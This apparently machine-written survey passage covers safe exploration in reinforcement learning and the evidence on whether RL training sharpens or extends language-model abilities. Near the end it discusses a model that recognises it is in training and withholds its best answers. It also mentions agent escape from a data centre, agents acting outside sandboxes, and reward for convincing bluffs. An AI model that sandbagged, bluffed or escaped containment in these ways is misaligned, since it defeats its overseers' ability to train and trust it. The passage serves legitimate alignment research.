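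Safety engineers have more general objections to arguments of this kind. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for advanced AI differ too much from those in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In those industries, a safety case follows a system from early design to decommissioning and rests on a continuing assessment of what could go wrong, whereas safety cases for AI are mostly arguments that a finished system is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision.

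The criticism of relying on tests of the finished system applies less to the debate sketch, which bases its argument on how developers train the model, both before and during deployment. UK AISI says it chose this approach partly because other industries had learned that safety cases need an understanding of how the system works. The criticism about assessing risks is more relevant, because Buhl and colleagues identify three ways the agent could cause serious harm (false research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but work through only the first. They don't present the sketch as a case a developer could use today, and they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

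## The view that a learner should not try everything

A debater that tries a weak argument loses one debate and can argue differently in the next, but some mistakes are permanent. A trap is a situation from which the learner can never regain its earlier prospects. A robot that drives off a cliff, for example, cannot use what it learns to do better later. Some theorists therefore think that guaranteeing thorough exploration is unsafe, because a learner can meet the guarantee only by trying actions that might be ruinous.

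### Resets and the diameter

The regret bounds for episodic learners such as UCBVI depend on a reset. After $H$ steps the environment returns the learner to the start, so the worst mistake loses at most $H$ in reward. Without resets, the first wrong choice in the 20-step lock would leave the learner in the dead end permanently. If all combinations were equally likely, no learner could do better than random guessing on its single attempt. R-MAX opens the lock quickly only because it returns to the start after each failure.

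Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that acts in one continuous run. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps track of every environment that is statistically consistent with the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. With probability $1-\delta$, its regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)},$$

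where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the diameter:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'}\, \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps needed to get from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

For each pair of states, the minimum is the expected travel time from one to the other by the fastest route. The diameter $D$ is the longest of these times. It appears in the bound because an exploring learner may enter a bad part of the environment and need up to $D$ steps to get back.

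Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the learner can leave the worse state with probability 1/1,000 per step, so the diameter is 1,000. With $\delta = 1\%$, the bound falls below the trivial limit of $T$ only after about 290 billion steps. If the chance of leaving is one in a million, the number rises to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ steps. If the learner can never leave, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

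A better algorithm would not remove this dependence on the diameter $D$. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any large enough $D$, some environment causes an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ once $T$ reaches $DSA$. At $T = DSA$, this bound equals 1.5% of $T$, so a learner may keep losing a fixed share of the reward for longer when the diameter is larger.

They also point out that researchers measure regret in different ways. Some earlier work compares the learner with the best policy from the states the learner has reached, so a learner in a trap where nothing earns a reward has no further regret. Jaksch and colleagues compare the learner with what the best policy would have earned on its own path, so the trapped learner's regret keeps growing.

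An infinite diameter can also have a harmless cause. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of the video game Breakout, where the list of possible states may include a brick wall with a hole in the middle, which the game can never produce from an intact wall. An optimistic learner assumes this unseen state might give the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach it, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, stops expecting an action to lead to an unseen state once it has tried the action often enough. With 22 states and two actions, the threshold is about 150 trials at the millionth step.

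The diameter in TUCRL's regret bound covers only the part of the environment that the learner can reach. But Fruit and colleagues assume that the learner can always get back to its starting state from there. This assumption holds in environments with resets but fails if the learner can reach a trap.

### A button in two possible worlds

A small example shows why no algorithm can solve the problem from its own experience. In each round, a learner can wait and receive a reward of ½, or press a button. Pressing the button fixes the reward for that round and every later round, whatever the learner does next. That reward is 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world.

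Waiting pays the same in both worlds, so the learner gets no information about the button until it presses it. Suppose it first presses in round $\tau$, out of $T$ rounds. In the good world it has lost ½ in each round it waited, or $\tfrac12(\tau-1)$ in total. In the bad world it loses ½ in each round from $\tau$ on, or $\tfrac12(T-\tau+1)$. Then

$$\tfrac12(\tau-1) + \tfrac12(T-\tau+1) = \tfrac12 T.$$

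If the learner never presses, it loses $T/2$ in the good world and nothing in the bad one, so its losses again sum to $T/2$. A learner that decides at random has the same sum on average. Its expected regret is therefore at least $T/4$ in one of the two worlds, and its average loss per round can't shrink to zero in both. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always waits loses 500 in the good world, one that presses at once loses 500 in the bad world, and one that tosses a coin at the start to choose between these loses 250 on average in each.

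More broadly, traps prevent any learner from guaranteeing sublinear regret across general environments, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter use a similar choice, in which the first action leads to either "heaven" or "hell". They also prove that no policy is at least as good as another in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one. This is because wherever two policies differ, there is a computable environment that rewards one policy's choice forever and punishes the other's forever.

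### When the prior decides

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each world it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as data come in. In the button example, its behaviour depends entirely on the prior. If it gives the good world a probability above ½, it presses at once. If it gives the good world a probability below ½, it never presses, and it never receives any data that could change that probability.

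Leike and Hutter show how extreme this can be for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment. They start with an ordinary prior and any computable policy, however poor. They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight of the ordinary prior.

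Following the policy can't change these weights, because both parts of the new prior predict the same observations. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains about 99% sure that any departure would be ruinous, so it values a departure at less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Such an agent could stay forever with any bandit option that gives some reward. It could also keep predicting only a third of bits correctly when random guessing would get half right.

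Leike and Hutter consider these priors unnatural, but they don't find a principled way to exclude them. They suggest adding exploration to the Bayesian agent, though they warn that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A Bayesian agent can also have good reasons to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can always earn a reward of ½ from a familiar action. An unfamiliar action yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Testing the unfamiliar action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed test at step 100, the chance that the action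 will ever yield 1 is only 1 in 103, and another test would lower the expected value to about 0.46 at most. The agent therefore does better to stop testing, even though it may never learn whether the action would eventually have yielded 1.

### What endless curiosity leads to

Since low regret is impossible when there are traps, some theorists settle for less. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as anyone could from its current position. In symbols,

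$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment, $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened to the agent before step $t$, and the two values are the discounted future rewards of the best policy and of the agent's own. The comparison starts from the agent's actual history, including any mistakes it has made.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a weak form of asymptotic optimality for Thompson sampling. This method picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before picking again. The expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero, but the agent may still make bad mistakes infinitely often as long as they become less and less likely. *A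 Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces an agent, Inq, for which the gap itself shrinks to zero with probability 1, provided the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

In the button example, suppose a Thompson sampler gives the good world a probability of 1%. Each time it samples an environment, it has a 1% chance of picking the good world and therefore pressing the button. Waiting doesn't change this probability, so the chance that it has pressed is 63% after 100 samples and over 99% after 500. If it is actually in the bad world, it never earns anything again once it has pressed. It is still asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better after the press.

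Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since each "might contain hidden treasure". To prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, they add a recoverability assumption. Under it, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and recover most of the value it would otherwise have had, with the shortfall vanishing over time. The bad world in the button example violates this assumption.

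Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger affects every agent that is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, as Inq is. They assume that the true environment never offers a position worth close to the maximum reward for ever (the No Heaven Assumption). Then, with probability 1, any event they can define either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call this inability "incapacitation", because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer harm itself.

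The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it keeps having the chance to jump off a cliff but jumps only seven times. Its experience fits a world in which the eighth jump leads to the maximum reward forever. In that world, it would miss this reward at every later opportunity, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. Since it has to be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, it must jump an eighth time, and the same argument applies to the ninth. If each attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

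Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap shrinks only on average over time. Either such an agent is destroyed, or opportunities for its destruction become too rare to make up a fixed share of the time. They add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even without the No Heaven Assumption.

The theorem doesn't establish how long any of this takes. An agent would also count as "incapacitated" if its operators had blocked its access to every danger, which might be exactly what they wanted. The argument also sets a very demanding standard: the agent must succeed in every computable world, including one where the eighth jump leads to paradise. A learner that knows enough to dismiss that possibility doesn't have to jump. Safe exploration methods provide such knowledge through a human helper or assumptions about the environment.

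### Learning from a mentor

In the button example, a helper who knows which world the learner is in could remove all the regret by answering one question. A helper who knows much less can still be useful.

Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work by Kosoy (2019) on environments with a finite number of states that the learner can fully observe. Kosoy's learner takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the learner's total regret stays finite however long it runs. The mentor doesn't need to know which of its actions is best, but the learner is protected only from traps that the mentor avoids. A mentor who takes the best action one time in ten makes about ten choices in a state, on average, before the learner sees the best action there. Like the counts in UCBVI, the method needs states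 that recur, so it can't work for long texts.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent for general environments, called Mentee. Most of the time it does what its current beliefs suggest will earn the most reward. When it explores, it hands control to the mentor instead of trying something itself. It does so at step $t$ with probability

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}.$$

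Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is how much Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from watching the mentor for $m$ steps in a row, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it asks. Because recent expectations count as well as current ones, Mentee has a real chance of watching for all $m$ steps, which matters because some things can be learned only from several consecutive actions.

The probability that Mentee asks the mentor shrinks to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty about the mentor and the environment, and if it kept asking with a probability above some fixed level, it would eventually learn more than there is to learn. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and possibly more. These results assume that Mentee's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee looks only a limited distance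 ahead. They don't establish how fast the requests decline.

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it asked for help in about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

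Mentee's guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it also compares values from the agent's own history. In the button example, suppose the mentor always waits and Mentee starts with a 60% belief in the good world. Whenever Mentee isn't exploring, it presses the button. If that belief is wrong, it earns nothing for ever, but the mentor would earn nothing from the same position either, so Mentee still satisfies the theorem. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead Mentee into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

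A pessimistic learner, unlike an optimistic one, chooses the plan with the best worst case among the environments that the data allow, so it would not press the button. On its own, it never presses the button in the good world either, and loses $T/2$ there. A mentor who sometimes presses the button could show the learner that pressing it is safe there.

The proposals also differ in whether the helper has to recognise danger. In some methods, a person watches the learner and blocks risky actions. Cohen and colleagues, who survey these methods, think this is better than Mentee if the person can spot the risk, because it interferes less with the learner. But a person may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions because it would never occur to them, and may not recognise the danger when the learner proposes it. Mentee needs a mentor who behaves safely, even if the mentor can't explain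 why. In other methods, the learner asks for help when a very low reward seems likely or when its situation doesn't resemble any it knows, so these methods depend on the learner's own judgement.

### Expanding a region known to be safe

Engineers often have no mentor but know something about the physics of the system. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) presents a method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), that uses such knowledge to explore without asking for help. SEE begins with a model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. From this model it computes a feasible zone, a set of state–action pairs from which the learner can satisfy the safety constraints forever, whichever of the possible next states occurs.

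The learner collects data only inside this zone. The data shrink the sets of possible next states, including some outside the zone. This makes the model more precise, which enlarges the zone. SEE repeats these steps until neither the model nor the zone can improve.

For example, suppose a robot near a cliff has found that a push moves it 0.1 metres when it stands at the 2-metre mark. Suppose also that this distance changes by at most 0.5 metres for every metre the starting point shifts. At 2.2 metres, the same push must move it between 0 and 0.2 metres, so it ends up between 2.2 and 2.4 metres. If the robot can stay safe from anywhere in that range, it can try the push there without risk.

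This works only if small changes in the situation have limited effects. Yang and colleagues prove that a feasible zone can't grow beyond what the current model allows unless data from inside the zone give information about what lies outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. The button lacks this continuity, since no amount of waiting gives information about pressing it. Many actions on a computer are similar, because changing one character in a command can change which files it deletes.

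The other strong assumptions are that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and that the initial model's sets always contain the true next state. If the initial model wrongly rules out a dangerous outcome, the zone may include a trap. Finding the most precise model that the data support is computationally hard, so the practical version removes only possibilities that pass a simpler test. This should make the zone smaller than necessary but no less safe. In tests on standard control problems, the method expanded its zone within a few rounds and never violated a constraint.

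### Training in a sandbox

A developer could reply that traps don't matter if training happens in a sandbox, a closed environment that people can restart. Yang and colleagues agree that a learner with an accurate simulator doesn't need safe exploration. Much language model training is like this, since each prompt starts afresh and a terrible answer does no direct damage outside the training run.

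The sandbox has to contain the agent, however, and in several cases in 2026 agents affected real systems outside it while their developers were training or testing them. Resets are also unavailable when a system keeps learning during deployment, as in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch. Continued exploration is then acceptable only in a low-stakes setting, meaning one where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

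Resets can also teach a system to take risks that are acceptable only when someone will undo the damage. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward 99% of the time and otherwise ruins the episode, which lowers the reward by 1. The shortcut gains 0.089 on average, so training in the sandbox reinforces it. A deployed system that takes the shortcut 100 times has a 63% chance of causing the damage at least once, and the damage may then be irreversible. More thorough exploration in the sandbox would only make the system more likely to find the shortcut.

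## Do trained language models reach behaviour their base model rarely produces?

The coverage results predict that a language model will struggle to learn behaviour its base model almost never produces. Optimists about exploration can reply that better algorithms would find that behaviour. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. They want to know whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities or only sharpens them, so that the model more reliably gives good answers it already gave occasionally.

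### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n \ge k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

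The second term is the fraction of all groups of $k$ responses from the $n$ that contain no correct response. Each group is a fair sample of $k$ attempts, so the estimate is unbiased. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the first formula gives a value that is too low on average. With one correct response out of ten and $k = 5$, the unbiased estimate is 50%, while the substitution gives 41%.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Pass@1, the average success rate, rises from 15.5% to 45%. Pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because 256 attempts at B included a success 92% of the time before training and less than 3% of the time after. A rise in pass@1 with a fall in pass@$k$ at large $k$ therefore suggests that training increased the probability of solutions the model already found often and reduced the probability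 of those it found rarely.

The training objective doesn't require this trade-off. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by $e^{1/\beta}$, so it would improve on B as well. But a training run that draws eight responses per prompt gets a correct answer to B in only about 8% of batches. In the other batches, no correct answer to B is reinforced, and updates for A can lower the success rate on B by changing the weights that both problems share.

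A claim that an answer lies "beyond" the base model must also specify a number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model normally gives every finite text some positive probability, however small. If $n$ attempts all fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about $3/n$.

### Evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, testing them on mathematics, programming and mathematics problems with images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions that others had trained. In almost every comparison, the trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew, on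 mathematics usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. All six policy-gradient methods they tried left pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. So training did not make the models reliable even on problems the base model could solve with enough attempts. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. A small KL penalty, which should keep the model close to its base, left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

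When $k$ is large, a model can score well by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. A base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so it has more chances to be right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

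Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model is weaker. They found that the base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, meaning it found their tokens likely on average, but they tested only two problems. A small difference in perplexity can also mean a huge difference in likelihood over a long text. If two 5,000-token solutions have perplexities of 1.20 and 1.25, the model is more than $10^{88}$ times as likely to produce the first.

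An experiment with random rewards also supports sharpening. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, and its test scores rose, as an earlier study had found. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model can only have become more consistent in what it already tended to do. The same training lowered another model's score: OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a school mathematics test. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also cite work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution matched or outperformed reinforcement learning.

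### Evidence for extension

The main evidence on the other side comes from longer training. ProRL, a 2025 training method, runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty to the current model. Its developers claim this expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the claim on individual questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each.

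Training sometimes extended the range of problems a model could solve. On three kinds of puzzle, a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. More often, training only helped the model succeed in fewer attempts. On a graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of questions at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model solved more questions than the base model at the first attempt (28% against 4%) but fewer within 1,024 attempts (30% against 40%).

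Across all the benchmarks, the second version of the ProRL model gained 48 questions that its base model had never solved and lost 175 that the base model had solved. Part of this imbalance arises because the base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841, so there were about three times as many to lose as to gain. The trained model lost about 7% of the questions the base model had solved and gained about 6% of those it hadn't. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model with 14 billion parameters, lost 0.9% and gained 3.5%, though it still lost more questions (23) than it gained (16).

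Luck also accounts for some of these changes. If two models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test that gives each model 8,192 attempts has a 47% chance of counting the question as solved for only one of them. But luck should add about equally to gains and losses, and losses were larger than gains for all eight trained models. The results therefore support a net loss of coverage, but they don't support Yue and colleagues' stronger claim that the base model limits what training can achieve.

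*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position. A curriculum gives the learner its training problems in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. A curriculum could work even if the coverage view is right. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and training on easier problems raises that to once in a hundred. The next stage of training then starts with much better coverage than the base model had.

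### Entropy collapse

Narrowing often accompanies entropy collapse. The entropy of a model's next-token distribution, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. It usually falls during reinforcement learning. If it gets close to zero, all responses to a prompt look alike, and sampling no longer explores anything.

But entropy collapse is only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Wu and colleagues found that token entropy can even rise while answers become less varied. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a common policy-gradient method, average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29, but the entropy of the final answers dropped from 1.61 to 0.61. The model's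 next-token predictions became more spread out on average, but it reached the same answer more often. A developer who monitors only token entropy could think that a model is still exploring when it has nearly settled on one answer.

### Setting the starting probability

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effect of coverage from other differences between problems. Clay and colleagues controlled coverage directly, using an exact line from a film as the target behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one version of each of four Qwen models to give the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third without this fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the complete line. The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples.

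| Model and preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, taught the line | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, taught the line | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught the line | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, taught the line | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, unprepared | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unprepared | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unprepared | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, unprepared | 0.00% | 0.00% |
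| All four, taught to avoid the line | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Training succeeded when the model's starting success rate was 3.5% or higher, and mostly stalled when it was below 0.5%. At 3.5%, the model made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues describe the run that began at 0.48% as a complete failure, but its success rate rose twentyfold, so more training might have been enough. No run started between 0.5% and 3.5%.

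The threshold also depends on the task. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. A version that started at 26.6% reached 85.9%. The unprepared model started at 3.9%, slightly above the rate that had been enough for the film line, but reached only 10.2%.

The unprepared model did much better with partial credit, reaching 92.2% when another language model checked its solution for five intermediate steps and rewarded each one. For the film line, a reward based on the number of edits separating the output from the target raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that its base model rarely shows.

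Their mathematics result doesn't fully establish this. A model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so the answer was well within the base model's reach. The version taught to avoid the answer started near zero and never gave the correct answer, even with partial credit, though it did learn some of the intermediate steps. The film line is better evidence for their conclusion, but the designers had to know the exact target to compute the reward. The five steps also came from a known solution.

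### Getting a first success on hard problems

Developers can rarely write such a detailed reward for every problem, so other researchers have tried to make the model's own attempts more productive. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts at each. They trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward for the same prompt, so a prompt has no effect on the weights if every attempt at it fails.

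The standard ways of encouraging exploration didn't help. A bonus for entropy made the model's outputs more and more random without making more problems solvable. Allowing larger updates after rare successes had much the same effect. They also tried training for pass@k directly. For a problem with success rate $p$, the gradient of that objective is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

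This points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient $\nabla p$ and differs only in size. When no sampled response is correct, the estimate of $\nabla p$ is zero, and multiplying it by $k$ still gives zero. In their tests, larger values of $k$ made the results worse.

Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once, and they include it in half of the hard training prompts. On the 20-step lock, this would be like receiving the first ten choices, which leaves 1,024 combinations to search instead of about a million. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the human text.

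When training used only the hard problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on them from 0.6% to 13.6% and pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%. POPE reached 15.5% and 42.5%. The difference in pass@1 was much larger when Qu and colleagues mixed in 1,000 easier problems, as developers usually do. Ordinary training then reached only 2.2% on the hard problems, while POPE reached 14.0%. They attribute ordinary training's drop to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already bring rewards and holds back progress on the rest. On two competition benchmarks not used in training, adding POPE to the same mixture raised pass@1 from 61.9% to 62.0% on AIME 2025 and from 37.0% to 40.5% on HMMT 2025.

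Ordinary reinforcement learning, without POPE, made substantial progress on problems that the base model had failed 128 times in a row. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the base model strictly limits what training can achieve. However, the model was trained on these same problems, so it may have partly learned their particular answers. On AIME 2025, the same run improved pass@1 by only about 1.5 percentage points over the base model.

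POPE works only if what the model learns with the opening carries over to the problem without it. Qu and colleagues think this happens because the model often revisits earlier steps, and so practises reasoning it could also reach by itself. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or mention the opening. The model then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

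Imitating the human solutions was much less effective than using them as a starting point. A model fine-tuned on the complete solutions solved only 2.0% of the hard problems at the first attempt, and it scored below the base model on both benchmarks. Qu and colleagues attribute these poor results to the human solutions being written in a very different style from the model's. But Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on a large mathematics dataset kept or increased its coverage on all six of their benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on the same model reduced coverage on four. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's reasoning extended what a model could solve. Examples can evidently add abilities, but whether they do depends a lot on how well they fit the way the model already reasons.

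#### Instructions and bonuses

One method that needs no solutions is to ask the model for different approaches. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) added one of five general instructions to some of the training prompts. One of their example instructions tells the model to ask what symmetry the problem has. They then trained the same model to give the successful responses without the instruction, since users wouldn't supply it.

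A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 25.6% pass@1 on five benchmarks with the method, up from 24.4% with ordinary training, a relative gain of 5.0%. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 34.5% with the method and 36.1% with ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions had increased the smaller base model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% and reduced the larger one's from 63.3% to 55.8%. Dilkes and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the method can help by comparing pass@k with and without the instructions before training, which takes little compute.

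Their method improved single-attempt performance without extending coverage. After training, the smaller model's pass@256 was 47.5%, below the base model's 51.2%, though the difference is only about four problems out of 120. The larger model's pass@256 didn't fall after training. This may have more to do with response length than with exploration, because 21.6% of the larger base model's responses exceeded the length limit, and training reduced this to 1.2%.

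Some researchers instead reward novelty in the content of a response. An outcome-based bonus favours rare final answers, and a representation-based bonus, as in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, favours responses that the network represents differently from the others. Either bonus can give the learner a signal even when every attempt fails, because some failures are more unusual than others. Qu and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses depend on sampling at least one correct response, but they tested only a bonus for token entropy. On problems like those of AIME, a model could collect the outcome-based bonus without improving its reasoning, by answering with each whole number up to 999 in turn.

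### Alignment behaviour is harder to test

These experiments used models that are small by current standards. The main comparisons of base and trained models stop at 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested a frontier model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models from much larger training runs would overtake the base model. Their results therefore don't establish a limit on what the most capable systems can learn.

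If the results carry over to alignment training, sharpening is often what a developer wants. A user normally sees one answer, so pass@1 matters more than pass@256. If a model already admits in 5% of its responses that it can't verify a proof, training could plausibly make this the usual response. If it admits this in only 0.1% of responses, a batch of eight will contain an admission less than 1% of the time, and training may go wrong in a way the mathematics experiments don't capture. In those experiments, a prompt with no successful response usually has no effect on the model, whereas partial marks for bluffs would keep training it to bluff more convincingly.

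The failure would also be harder to notice. In mathematics, a score of zero shows that the model is missing something, and researchers can choose problems whose answers they know. With human ratings, a developer who sees rewards level off at 0.4 may not know that a response worth 1 exists. If 8,192 attempts produced no honest admission, the developer could conclude that the model gives one less than about once in 2,700 attempts, but wouldn't learn how much reward the model is missing. Pass@k therefore can't supply the evidence that Buhl and colleagues want for debate training, even for a model that isn't deliberately avoiding anything.

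Like fine-tuning on written examples, these remedies work best when the developer knows which behaviour is missing. For example, the developer could instruct the model to say which steps of a proof it could not check. The model would then make these admissions more often during training, and could learn to make them without the instruction. This may be safer than fine-tuning on human-written admissions, because imitating human solutions worked badly in the POPE experiments.

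Because of this loss of coverage, training a model heavily on mathematics first could make some desirable behaviour too rare for later alignment training to find. None of these experiments measured this for honesty or similar behaviour. Some indirect evidence suggests that the damage may stay mostly within the subject of the training. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on mathematics prompts, its score on general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its score on following instructions from about 79% to 77%. But both scores are averages over common kinds of question, so they wouldn't show whether the model had stopped giving a response that was already rare.

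## Does a guarantee hold when the model being trained chooses what to sample?

In the mathematics experiments, models missed good answers because they had never learned to produce them or had become less likely to. A more capable model might be able to give the best answer, but recognise that it is in training and withhold it. The exploration theorems would still be true, but a developer could learn very little from them, because they assume that something other than the model decides what to try.

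In the theorems, a designer writes a rule $A$ that picks each trial from the data so far, $h_t$. In language-model training, the trial is a response that the network itself writes:

$$a_t = A(h_t) \;\text{ in the theorems}, \qquad y_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x_t) \;\text{ in language-model training},$$

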